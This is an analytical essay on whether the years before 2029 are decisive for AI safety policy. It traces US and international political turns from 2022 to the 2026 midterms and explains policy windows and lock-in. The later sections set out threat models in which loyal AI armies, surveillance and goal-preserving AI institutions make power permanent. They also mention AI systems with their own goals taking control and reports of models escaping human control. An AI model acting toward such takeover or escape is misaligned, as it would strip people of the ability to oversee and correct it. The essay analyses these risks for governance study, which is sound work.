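# Political turnover and AI safety: is the present unusually decisive for AI governance?

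## What the question asks

AI safety policy is government policy on severe risks from artificial intelligence. AI systems might help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, deceive their users, or escape human control. A government can respond by requiring tests, funding specialist institutes or slowing development. It can also decide that the drawbacks of such measures outweigh the benefits. Governments have shifted between these positions since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and many politicians first took an interest in the subject.

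Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, illustrates the swings with one series of international meetings. The UK hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

If hostility to AI safety passes with the next election, as swings like this suggest it could, it does less harm than it seems to, because a new government can put things right. But a victory for safety won today may be reversed too. Supporters of safety rules can't take comfort from the first possibility and ignore the second without some reason to expect good policies to last longer than bad ones.

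Observers disagree about whether the hostility will pass. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicts that "the political tides will turn" as evidence of harm accumulates, roughly as happened with cars and television. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, calls the hostile turn "not just a temporary setback" and wants safety advocates to change strategy. Both could be right, because the harms at issue in the Brookings article are biased facial recognition and dangerous autonomous vehicles, and a public backlash over those could produce plenty of law without addressing the catastrophic risks that worry Leicht.

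Later governments also cannot recover lost time. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for advanced AI, argues that the necessary institutions take years to build and that society "cannot afford to wait" until the dangerous capabilities exist. If so, four years under a government hostile to AI safety would mean four lost years of preparation, even if the next government reversed every decision. How much that matters depends on when those capabilities arrive.

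### Three periods

Two terms help define "arrive". A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems of its time, so which systems count changes as the technology improves. Transformative AI is AI that can do most research and economic work, including improving AI. *Radical Optionality* instead defines it by its consequences, as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do most research and economic work would probably cause such a transition, though perhaps after a delay while firms and governments put it to use. Most proposed safety rules apply to frontier models, while the argument for urgency depends largely on transformative AI.

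The comparison covers three periods: the present, which lasts until Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029; the rest of the decade, from 2029 to 2035; and the decades after 2035. A new Congress sits from January 2027, partway through the first period, with Democrats in control of both chambers after the midterms, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

The useful comparison is between the present and what follows it. Comparing the present with the whole decade from 2025 to 2035 is flawed because the present is part of that decade, so anything that makes the present important makes the decade important too.

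### What can lock in

Lock-in is a state in which an attitude, a rule or a distribution of power has become very hard to reverse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, objects that definitions like this one leave out rulers who could change course at any time but never do. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society locks in at a particular moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in in this sense comes in degrees, and the feature can keep changing after it locks in. For example, if either the US or China came to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the dominant country's system of government might change a great deal over later centuries, but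 it could still matter enormously which country it had been.

Political attitudes to AI safety can become hard to change. The Californian safety bill SB 1047 failed in 2024, and *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) noted that the bill's critics had largely kept opposing it even after substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they already knew each other and which lines of attack to use. If a political party made that opposition part of its identity, its new politicians would adopt it without having read the bill.

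Rules and institutions can also become locked in. The Twenty-Second Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. FactCheck.org's *Can Trump Serve a Third Term?* traces it to Franklin Roosevelt's long hold on the office. The limit still applies, though hardly anyone now votes based on their feelings about Roosevelt.

The distribution of power is the most drastic case. Forethought imagines a single dominant military power that trains an AI to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over the military and the police. The power's leaders store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the AIs now enforcing the constitution still have the same goals. This arrangement could, in principle, last indefinitely.

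These things don't always occur together. The two-term limit is a law that has outlasted the mood that produced it. Conversely, Leicht's account of 2022 to 2024 describes a great deal of awareness-raising that left few secure rules. And one company or country could gain overwhelming power even under a government that sincerely cared about safety.

Suppose a Congress hostile to AI regulation passes a preemption law, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The hostility might fade within two years, but the law would stay until both chambers voted to repeal it and the president signed the repeal or Congress overrode a veto. So it matters both whether a hostile political climate passes and what laws it leaves behind. Political scientists have measured how often laws survive a change of government.

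### Pivotal and merely eventful periods

A period is pivotal if a given effort changes the long-run outcome more than the same effort would at another time. An eventful period isn't necessarily pivotal. In a year full of summits, hearings and campaign spending, one more organisation may make no difference if hundreds are already trying to influence every vote. A quiet year in which three officials draft a definition that later laws copy could be far more pivotal.

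MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, develops a closely related idea on the scale of centuries. He rates a time by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. An earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), compares the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. More may have happened in the twentieth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so a single person might have had more effect then.

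Influence also depends on knowledge. MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but has no way of knowing it. In his terms, the moment is pivotal but the hunter-gatherer is not influential, because nobody could deliberately turn effort into a good result. AI policy has a milder version of this problem, in that people can misdirect their effort at an important moment. According to Leicht, some early warnings made AI-assisted pathogen development seem more urgent to policymakers than the evidence justified. When later findings suggested that the current risk was limited, the people who had relied on those warnings lost credibility.

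A small calculation in MacAskill's paper shows how the choice between acting and waiting works. Let the best use of a unit of resources today be worth 1. If a later person has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of one worth only 0.5, passing the resources on is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25,

and waiting wins. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the sum becomes

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65,

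and the resources should go out now. A donor who must choose between work on the Congress of 2027 and work on the administration of 2029 faces the same sum, except that nobody knows the numbers.

### Policy windows

To succeed, effort also needs a policy window, a short period in which a proposal that was stuck can pass. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* set out the multiple streams framework. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that Kingdon built on the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably.

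Kingdon sorted this disorder into three streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe as follows:

- The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention.
- The policy stream holds the ideas and worked-out proposals that people inside and outside government have developed.
- The politics stream holds the political conditions, such as the national mood and who is in office.

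A proposal gets onto the agenda when the three streams line up. This seldom happens without the people Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, who spend time, energy and money persuading others that their favoured proposal answers a problem already attracting attention. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* lists a change of administration and a shift in the national mood among the typical reasons a policy window opens. A window closes when the problem seems fixed, a crisis passes, a key person leaves or people can't agree on one alternative.

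The release of ChatGPT opened a window for AI safety, but Leicht judged in 2024 that it had been too small for advocates' ambitions. The problem stream was weak because most of the dangerous capabilities did not exist yet, so the costs of regulation were immediate and the benefits hypothetical. Two years later the difficulty was politics. In September 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

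Another window for AI legislation may open soon. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) forecasts that it will open soon after the new Congress takes its seats and close around late 2027, when the presidential primaries get going, because candidates who want to campaign on an issue have little reason to settle it first. Leicht thought the president would probably sign whatever passed, since vetoing a rare bipartisan agreement would hurt Vance's chances of becoming president. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026), written after the election for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the veto as a real obstacle and expects it to favour light regulation. If Londono is right, mainly modest laws could pass during this window.

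Kingdon designed the framework to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and other scholars later extended it to cover the passing of laws. DeLeo and colleagues also cite a review of more than 300 articles, which found that researchers use Kingdon's terms without always defining them the same way. A window is much easier to identify after a law has passed than before. A window also doesn't make a period pivotal, since a law that passes easily may be undone just as easily.

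### The electoral calendar

In the United States, part of the politics stream follows a timetable. Federal law sets House elections for the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of every even-numbered year (Justia, *2023 U.S. Code*, 2023). Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years (Ballotpedia, *Classes of United States Senators*). Under the Twentieth Amendment, new congressional terms start on 3 January and presidential terms on 20 January (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*).

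| Election day | Offices | New terms begin | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | House, Senate Class II | January 2027 | The present |
| 7 November 2028 | President, House, Senate Class III | January 2029 | Rest of the decade |
| 5 November 2030 | House, Senate Class I | January 2031 | Rest of the decade |
| 2 November 2032 | President, House, Senate Class II | January 2033 | Rest of the decade |
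| 7 November 2034 | House, Senate Class III | January 2035 | Rest of the decade |
| 4 November 2036 | President, House, Senate Class I | January 2037 | After 2035 |

Trump has won two presidential elections, so the Twenty-Second Amendment bars him from winning a third, and a new presidential term begins in January 2029. But political turnover will be only partial. Senators elected to full terms in November 2026 serve until January 2033, when the next presidential term also ends. A president who wins in 2028 and again in 2032 would hold office until January 2037.

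The US gets most of the attention here because the companies with the most capable models are American, and because its government has many ways to control them. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that a president could slow AI development even without new authority from Congress. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists China, the EU and the UK alongside the US among the states that shape advanced AI. The EU has a broad AI law, the AI Act, whose durability is now being tested. The UK is a test case for political turnover, since according to Leicht (2024) the Labour government mostly upheld its Conservative predecessor's safety commitments. China has no competitive national elections. It is relevant mainly because opponents of American rules cite it as a rival, and because it is a possible partner in a negotiated slowdown.

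### Three positions

Some people think the present is decisive because AI may soon let whoever is in power make their rules or dominance nearly permanent. Choices made before 2029 could then have effects that later politics cannot undo. Others expect governments to act seriously only when the harms are plain and new leaders are in office, so they think the 2028 election and the political opportunities after it matter most. A third group thinks later decades may matter more because they expect people after 2035 to know more and have greater resources. On this view, much of today's effort would do the most good as preparation.

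MacAskill is a source for two of these positions. The case for the present relies on the mechanisms of lock-in described in Forethought's essay, though the essay is about events within our lifetimes, not specifically before 2029. Much of the case for waiting comes from the 2020 paper. The two works are compatible, because a century can carry a serious risk of lock-in without being the most influential century.

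## How the politics of AI turned between 2022 and 2026

The political climate around AI, meaning the prevailing stance of governments, legislatures and the public, has turned four times since late 2022. No election started any of these turns, though Donald Trump's 2024 victory greatly strengthened the second. So the climate can turn without an election, and a change of government doesn't always coincide with a turn.

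### ChatGPT and Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that 58% of American adults had heard of it within four months. By then, a widely read open letter had called for a pause in training more powerful systems. By late May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before Congress and warned of human extinction.

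Governments responded within the year. The UK put £100 million into a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. The G7 group of rich democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which covered testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies, and in October 2023 he signed an executive order directing developers to evaluate the safety of their models and to report on those with potential military uses.

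The high point was the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The US, China, the EU and others signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

A new capability that anyone could try at home, together with warnings from the people building it, apparently caused the turn. Party politics can't explain it, because a Conservative government in London and a Democratic one in Washington moved in the same direction at nearly the same time.

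The agreement was weaker than it looked. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said in a London speech that existential threats were "profound" but asked for equal attention to harms AI was already causing. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats the speech as an implicit reply to the summit's agenda. "AI safety" came to cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe, which later gave Republicans a reason to distrust everything under that label.

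### The retreat from safety

In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's planned AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, it was working with Germany and Italy against such rules. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company.

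The clearest American sign of the turn came from California, a Democratic state, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 after both chambers of the legislature had passed it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Much of the industry had lobbied against the bill. The Democrat Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump, supported it.

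Trump won the presidency five weeks later and revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vance told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The US and the UK refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

Other democracies softened their language. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name. The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. Only four of the thirty members of the Canadian government's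 AI strategy task force focused on safety, according to one of the four in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026).

The British institute's new name changed little for severe risks, because the institute went on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The withdrawn directive and the missing promises on bias mattered more to people worried about everyday harms.

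This turn began before Trump was elected, so his election seems to be only part of the explanation. The French reversal came a year before the election and the Californian veto five weeks before. Kraus also blames competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. The election probably turned a gradual shift into deliberate policy, because it gave the sceptics control of the American government and gave other governments a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over technology rules.

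### The states and the data centres

The third turn began in a Republican Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

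Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Blackburn had spent the previous days negotiating a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. When she abandoned the compromise, the ban was clearly going to fail, and Cruz voted to remove it too. Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban may not have wanted states to regulate AI, but the result showed that preemption without federal standards couldn't pass the Senate in that form.

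It didn't change Trump's mind either. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* notes that the order set the White House against voters in both Democratic and Republican states, from California to South Dakota, and disrupted the usual political positions.

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, grew over the same period. People living nearby worry about their electricity bills, water and air. By the summer of 2026 the public backlash against AI had focused on data centres, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. The article predicted that politicians would find inflation a better target, because AI companies' demand for memory chips, building workers and electricity was pushing up prices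 for everybody, while data centres affect only some places and have the support of construction unions.

This was a turn against the AI industry more than towards AI safety. Someone can vote against a data centre because of a water bill and have no opinion on whether AI could help build a biological weapon. But companies need data centres to train larger models, so enough local refusals could slow AI development even if no voter intended that.

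The second and third turns also overlapped. In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, Kraus described democracies as retreating from AI safety. That was true of national governments and international meetings, but American states were moving in a different direction from the White House and passing new AI laws, including 18 in California.

### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. The White House responded by considering tighter control of new models, which was surprising given its record. Weeks earlier the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios reported that by early May officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models anyway. By then the Commerce Department had also signed agreements to test models from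 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 6 May Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release new models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

A new capability seems to have caused this turn, as it did the first. But a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that officials had started on a related security framework before Mythos came out, so the model may have sped up a change already under way.

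The order nearly failed when the White House cancelled the 21 May signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some of the invited heads of leading AI companies already in the air. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Days earlier, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had pressed the president from the other side, urging him to make testing mandatory.

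Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a public ceremony. Developers can volunteer a powerful model for government inspection before release, and the government can have the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order opens by restating the administration's refusal to burden AI companies with regulation.

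The order was modest by the standards of 2023. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasts Biden's mandate with Trump's voluntary framework. Still, a government that had mocked safety in Paris was now asking to inspect models before release. The cancelled signing ceremony also shows why some reversals shouldn't count as turns. A phone call delayed the order by twelve days, but the worry about cyberattacks behind it remained in June.

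### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for much more in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei had previously favoured starting with transparency rules. The journalist Shakeel Hashim had criticised that position in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* as too timid for someone predicting extreme danger.

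The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on a joint AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow the AI race. Trump responded by declaring full speed ahead, according to the headline of Oliphant (2026), *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*.

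Trump did offer AI companies a kind of alternative, an accord that the White House published on 29 September. In it, the companies promised to run their own safeguards, accept outside audits and have their boards oversee the work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the text, according to reporting cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The accord created no regulator but left room for later legislation.

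In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

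Sacks's objection deserves some weight, because Anthropic could afford compliance costs that might put a small rival out of business. But Amodei's waiting period would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models, Anthropic included, so self-interest doesn't explain the whole plan.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 4 December they had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*), with two Louisiana seats still to be decided in runoffs on 12 December. No party has won that many House seats since the Democrats took 267 in 1990 (Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

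In the Senate the Democrats gained nine seats. They will have 56 votes to the Republicans' 44, counting two independents who sit with them.

| Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 260 | 173 | 2 |
| Senate | 56 (including 2 independents) | 44 | 0 |

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Political groups focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the elections. Groups that favour faster development spent $27.9 million of this, and their safety-minded and populist opponents spent the other $44.4 million.

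Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI "does not seem to have decided people's votes" outside certain local races and the ballot measures, and warns against concluding that Americans voted for AI regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise finds that AI was rarely the main issue. In Mississippi, which elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years, the price of beef was a campaign issue (Gioino, 2026, *Mississippi elects first Democratic senator in 44 years*).

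However, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can name several major factors, and someone who always votes Democratic can name AI even if it didn't change their vote. The poll suggests that voters were thinking about AI, but it doesn't show that AI changed who won any seats.

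The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, since they were only about data centres. But they were local, and communities that put a data centre on the ballot are probably more worried about data centres than most.

If enough members of Congress believe that AI cost their colleagues seats, that belief will affect how they vote, whether or not it is true. Eight days after the election, Hawley endorsed a national moratorium on data centres, becoming the highest-ranking Republican to do so, according to a Politico report quoted in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026).

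### The FRONTIER Act and the veto

The new majority could start from the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set national rules for the most advanced models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer. They include published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits, reports of serious safety incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also replace differing state rules with national standards, which is much of its appeal to the industry.

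Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had tried a broader draft in June. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats were also reluctant to give Republicans a success before the midterms (Hashim, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

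The election removed the Democrats' tactical reason for delay and left them in control of the congressional calendar. What they can pass depends on three vote thresholds. A simple majority is enough in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the 56 Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 28 to 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

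The votes of four Republican senators look attainable, given how many in the party were already alarmed in September. Getting the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder, so a strong bill would probably need Trump's signature to become law. Hashim expects something tougher than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. Hashim argues that the defeat may turn Trump against the advisers who opposed regulation, and that companies will oppose it less in case a Democrat wins in 2028. This is plausible but speculative. Trump signed an order on prerelease testing in June only after cutting it back, and in September he preferred promises from companies to a law.

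Without the president's agreement, congressional committees can investigate companies and agencies and call executives to testify, and the Senate can reject nominees. Congress can also bargain over spending, because a president who vetoes a funding bill risks shutting down part of the government. Franzen lists these powers but cautions that the election doesn't by itself reverse any executive policy. Hearings can't make a company delay a dangerous model, though they can put facts on the record.

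### China

The political climate around AI has been changing in China too, without an election. In 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement.

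The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons for wanting to keep AI under control. But it weakens the argument, which Sacks and Trump used in May, that American caution would give China the lead. Hashim had argued in July, in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, that Beijing agreed with Washington more than either would admit.

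### How long the turns lasted

| Turn began | Starting event | Apparent cause | Months until the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | New capability | 22 |
| September 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Lobbying and competition, then an election | 9 |
| July 2025 | Senate's 99–1 vote | Defence of state laws, then local anger at data centres | 9 |
| April 2026 | Announcement of Mythos | New capability | 8 so far |

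The three completed intervals average 13 months, much shorter than a presidential term. The average depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of turns between them, so it is sensitive to how turns are counted, which is a matter of judgement. Someone who looked only at the White House would skip the Senate vote and date the second turn to Trump's inauguration in January 2025. That would leave two completed intervals, of about 26 and 15 months, with an average of 20.

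A four-year record also can't contain a ten-year swing, so the short average is no evidence that long swings don't happen. The presidency changed hands only once in that time, while the technology, the economy and relations with China were changing too, which makes it impossible to isolate the election's effect. Both turns that followed a new capability brought governments closer to safety measures, and more such capabilities may be coming, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. Four turns also can't show whether politics is swinging back and forth, in which case it would turn against safety again after 2026, or whether concern is rising slowly and the second turn only interrupted it.

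## The case that the present is decisive

The case for treating the years before January 2029 as decisive has four premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive under the present government or soon after it.
2. Once it arrives, the people in power may be able to make their arrangements permanent.
3. Early rules, institutions and alliances shape later ones.
4. The people who would block rules later are gaining money and organisation.

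The case depends most on whether the effects are permanent. If later governments could undo whatever happens before 2029, the early arrival of advanced AI would make the present eventful and perhaps harmful, but not decisive.

The argument can hold even if advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a small chance of a permanent mistake can matter more than a large chance of a temporary one. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes a scenario in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. American companies would be in the lead, governments would still make little use of AI, and there would be no binding international agreement on it. Institutions would have to cope largely as they were in 2026.

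### How AI could stop political turnover

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman identify four things that have destabilised governments: rebellion from within, the ageing and death of leaders, foreign intervention, and new technologies that favour new values. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all four. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, which is a higher bar than transformative AI.

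Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure, and the mills went back to their owners. The court had no soldiers, so its ruling took effect only because Truman and the officials under him accepted it. A president whose soldiers, police and administrators were AI systems loyal to one person would have less reason to accept such a ruling. *The closing window for AI governance*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that such loyalty could make coups possible even in established democracies.

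Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers joined a revolt or stood aside. If a government had loyal AI soldiers, rebels would have to defeat its army outright, and AI surveillance would make it hard for them to organise. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would bring the annual cost down to between $300 and $15,000 by 2032. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government could probably manage with much less surveillance.

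Many policies have also ended because the ruler behind them died. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, after Mary had died, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Forethought uses the two queens to show how commonly rulers try to entrench their beliefs, but the example also shows that a ruler's death can defeat the attempt. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AI to imitate his personality and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, such a regime might never have ended.

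The evidence on how much death contributes to political turnover is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power before they would die of old age. If so, loyal AI soldiers would do more to stop political turnover than longer lives would.

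### Institutions that keep their goals

A loyal army still needs someone or something to direct it after its first commander is gone. One candidate is an AI that enforces a constitution, with stored copies of the original AI used to check its successors.

Storing the goals accurately is the easy part. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and a vote among five has about a 0.001% chance. The institution would keep copies in many places, since a fire or an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building.

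Keeping the AI's goals stable while it learns is harder. An AI that runs a country has to absorb new facts, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, new experiences might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting most systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting difficult decisions to several fresh copies that are given the evidence in different orders.

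A majority vote among copies of an AI protects against random drift, but it would fail if the same argument changed every copy's mind. To prevent this, an institution could keep its AIs away from the argument, or even halt philosophy and technological progress altogether, which would be a terrible way to run a civilisation but might be stable.

All this assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose, which nobody yet knows how to do. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in needs only an easier version of this, because human-level systems would be enough and a government with no serious rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check them. If nobody solves even the easier version, AI systems with goals of their own might take control, and their control could be just as permanent.

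The same methods could also protect good arrangements. For example, an institution could resist every source of change except voting, so that elections continued and nobody could abolish them. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship might therefore want some kinds of lock-in.

### A lasting lead

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years because other countries defeated it. A permanent government would need protection from foreign powers as well as from its own people.

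Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume this protection. They ask what an institution could do if it already had uncontested military and economic dominance, which no country has today. Forethought gives a reason to expect such protection. Once AI improves AI, progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes a decisive advantage. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. Two powers could also program their military AIs to enforce a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do.

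A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can expect to stay in power for 10 years and uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because the periods double in length, the government can last a long time by getting through only a few of them. If each period has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 59% chance of completing five periods (310 years) and a 35% chance of completing ten (10,230 years).

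Escape velocity matters for the present because a government could pass the point of no return years before the technology that makes power permanent arrives. It could do so by securing its position for just long enough to get that technology. MacAskill thinks escape velocity is probably already possible.

### Which steps need superhuman AI?

| Step | AI needed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
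| Watching the population | Roughly today's | Personal data and a government willing to use it |
| Replacing officials | About human level | Reliable obedience, and officials who help to replace themselves |
| Replacing soldiers and police | About human level, plus robots | The same, and money to build them |
| Preserving goals for generations | About human level | Reliable control over the AI's goals |
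| Dominating other great powers | Probably far above human level | A lead that rivals can't close or steal |
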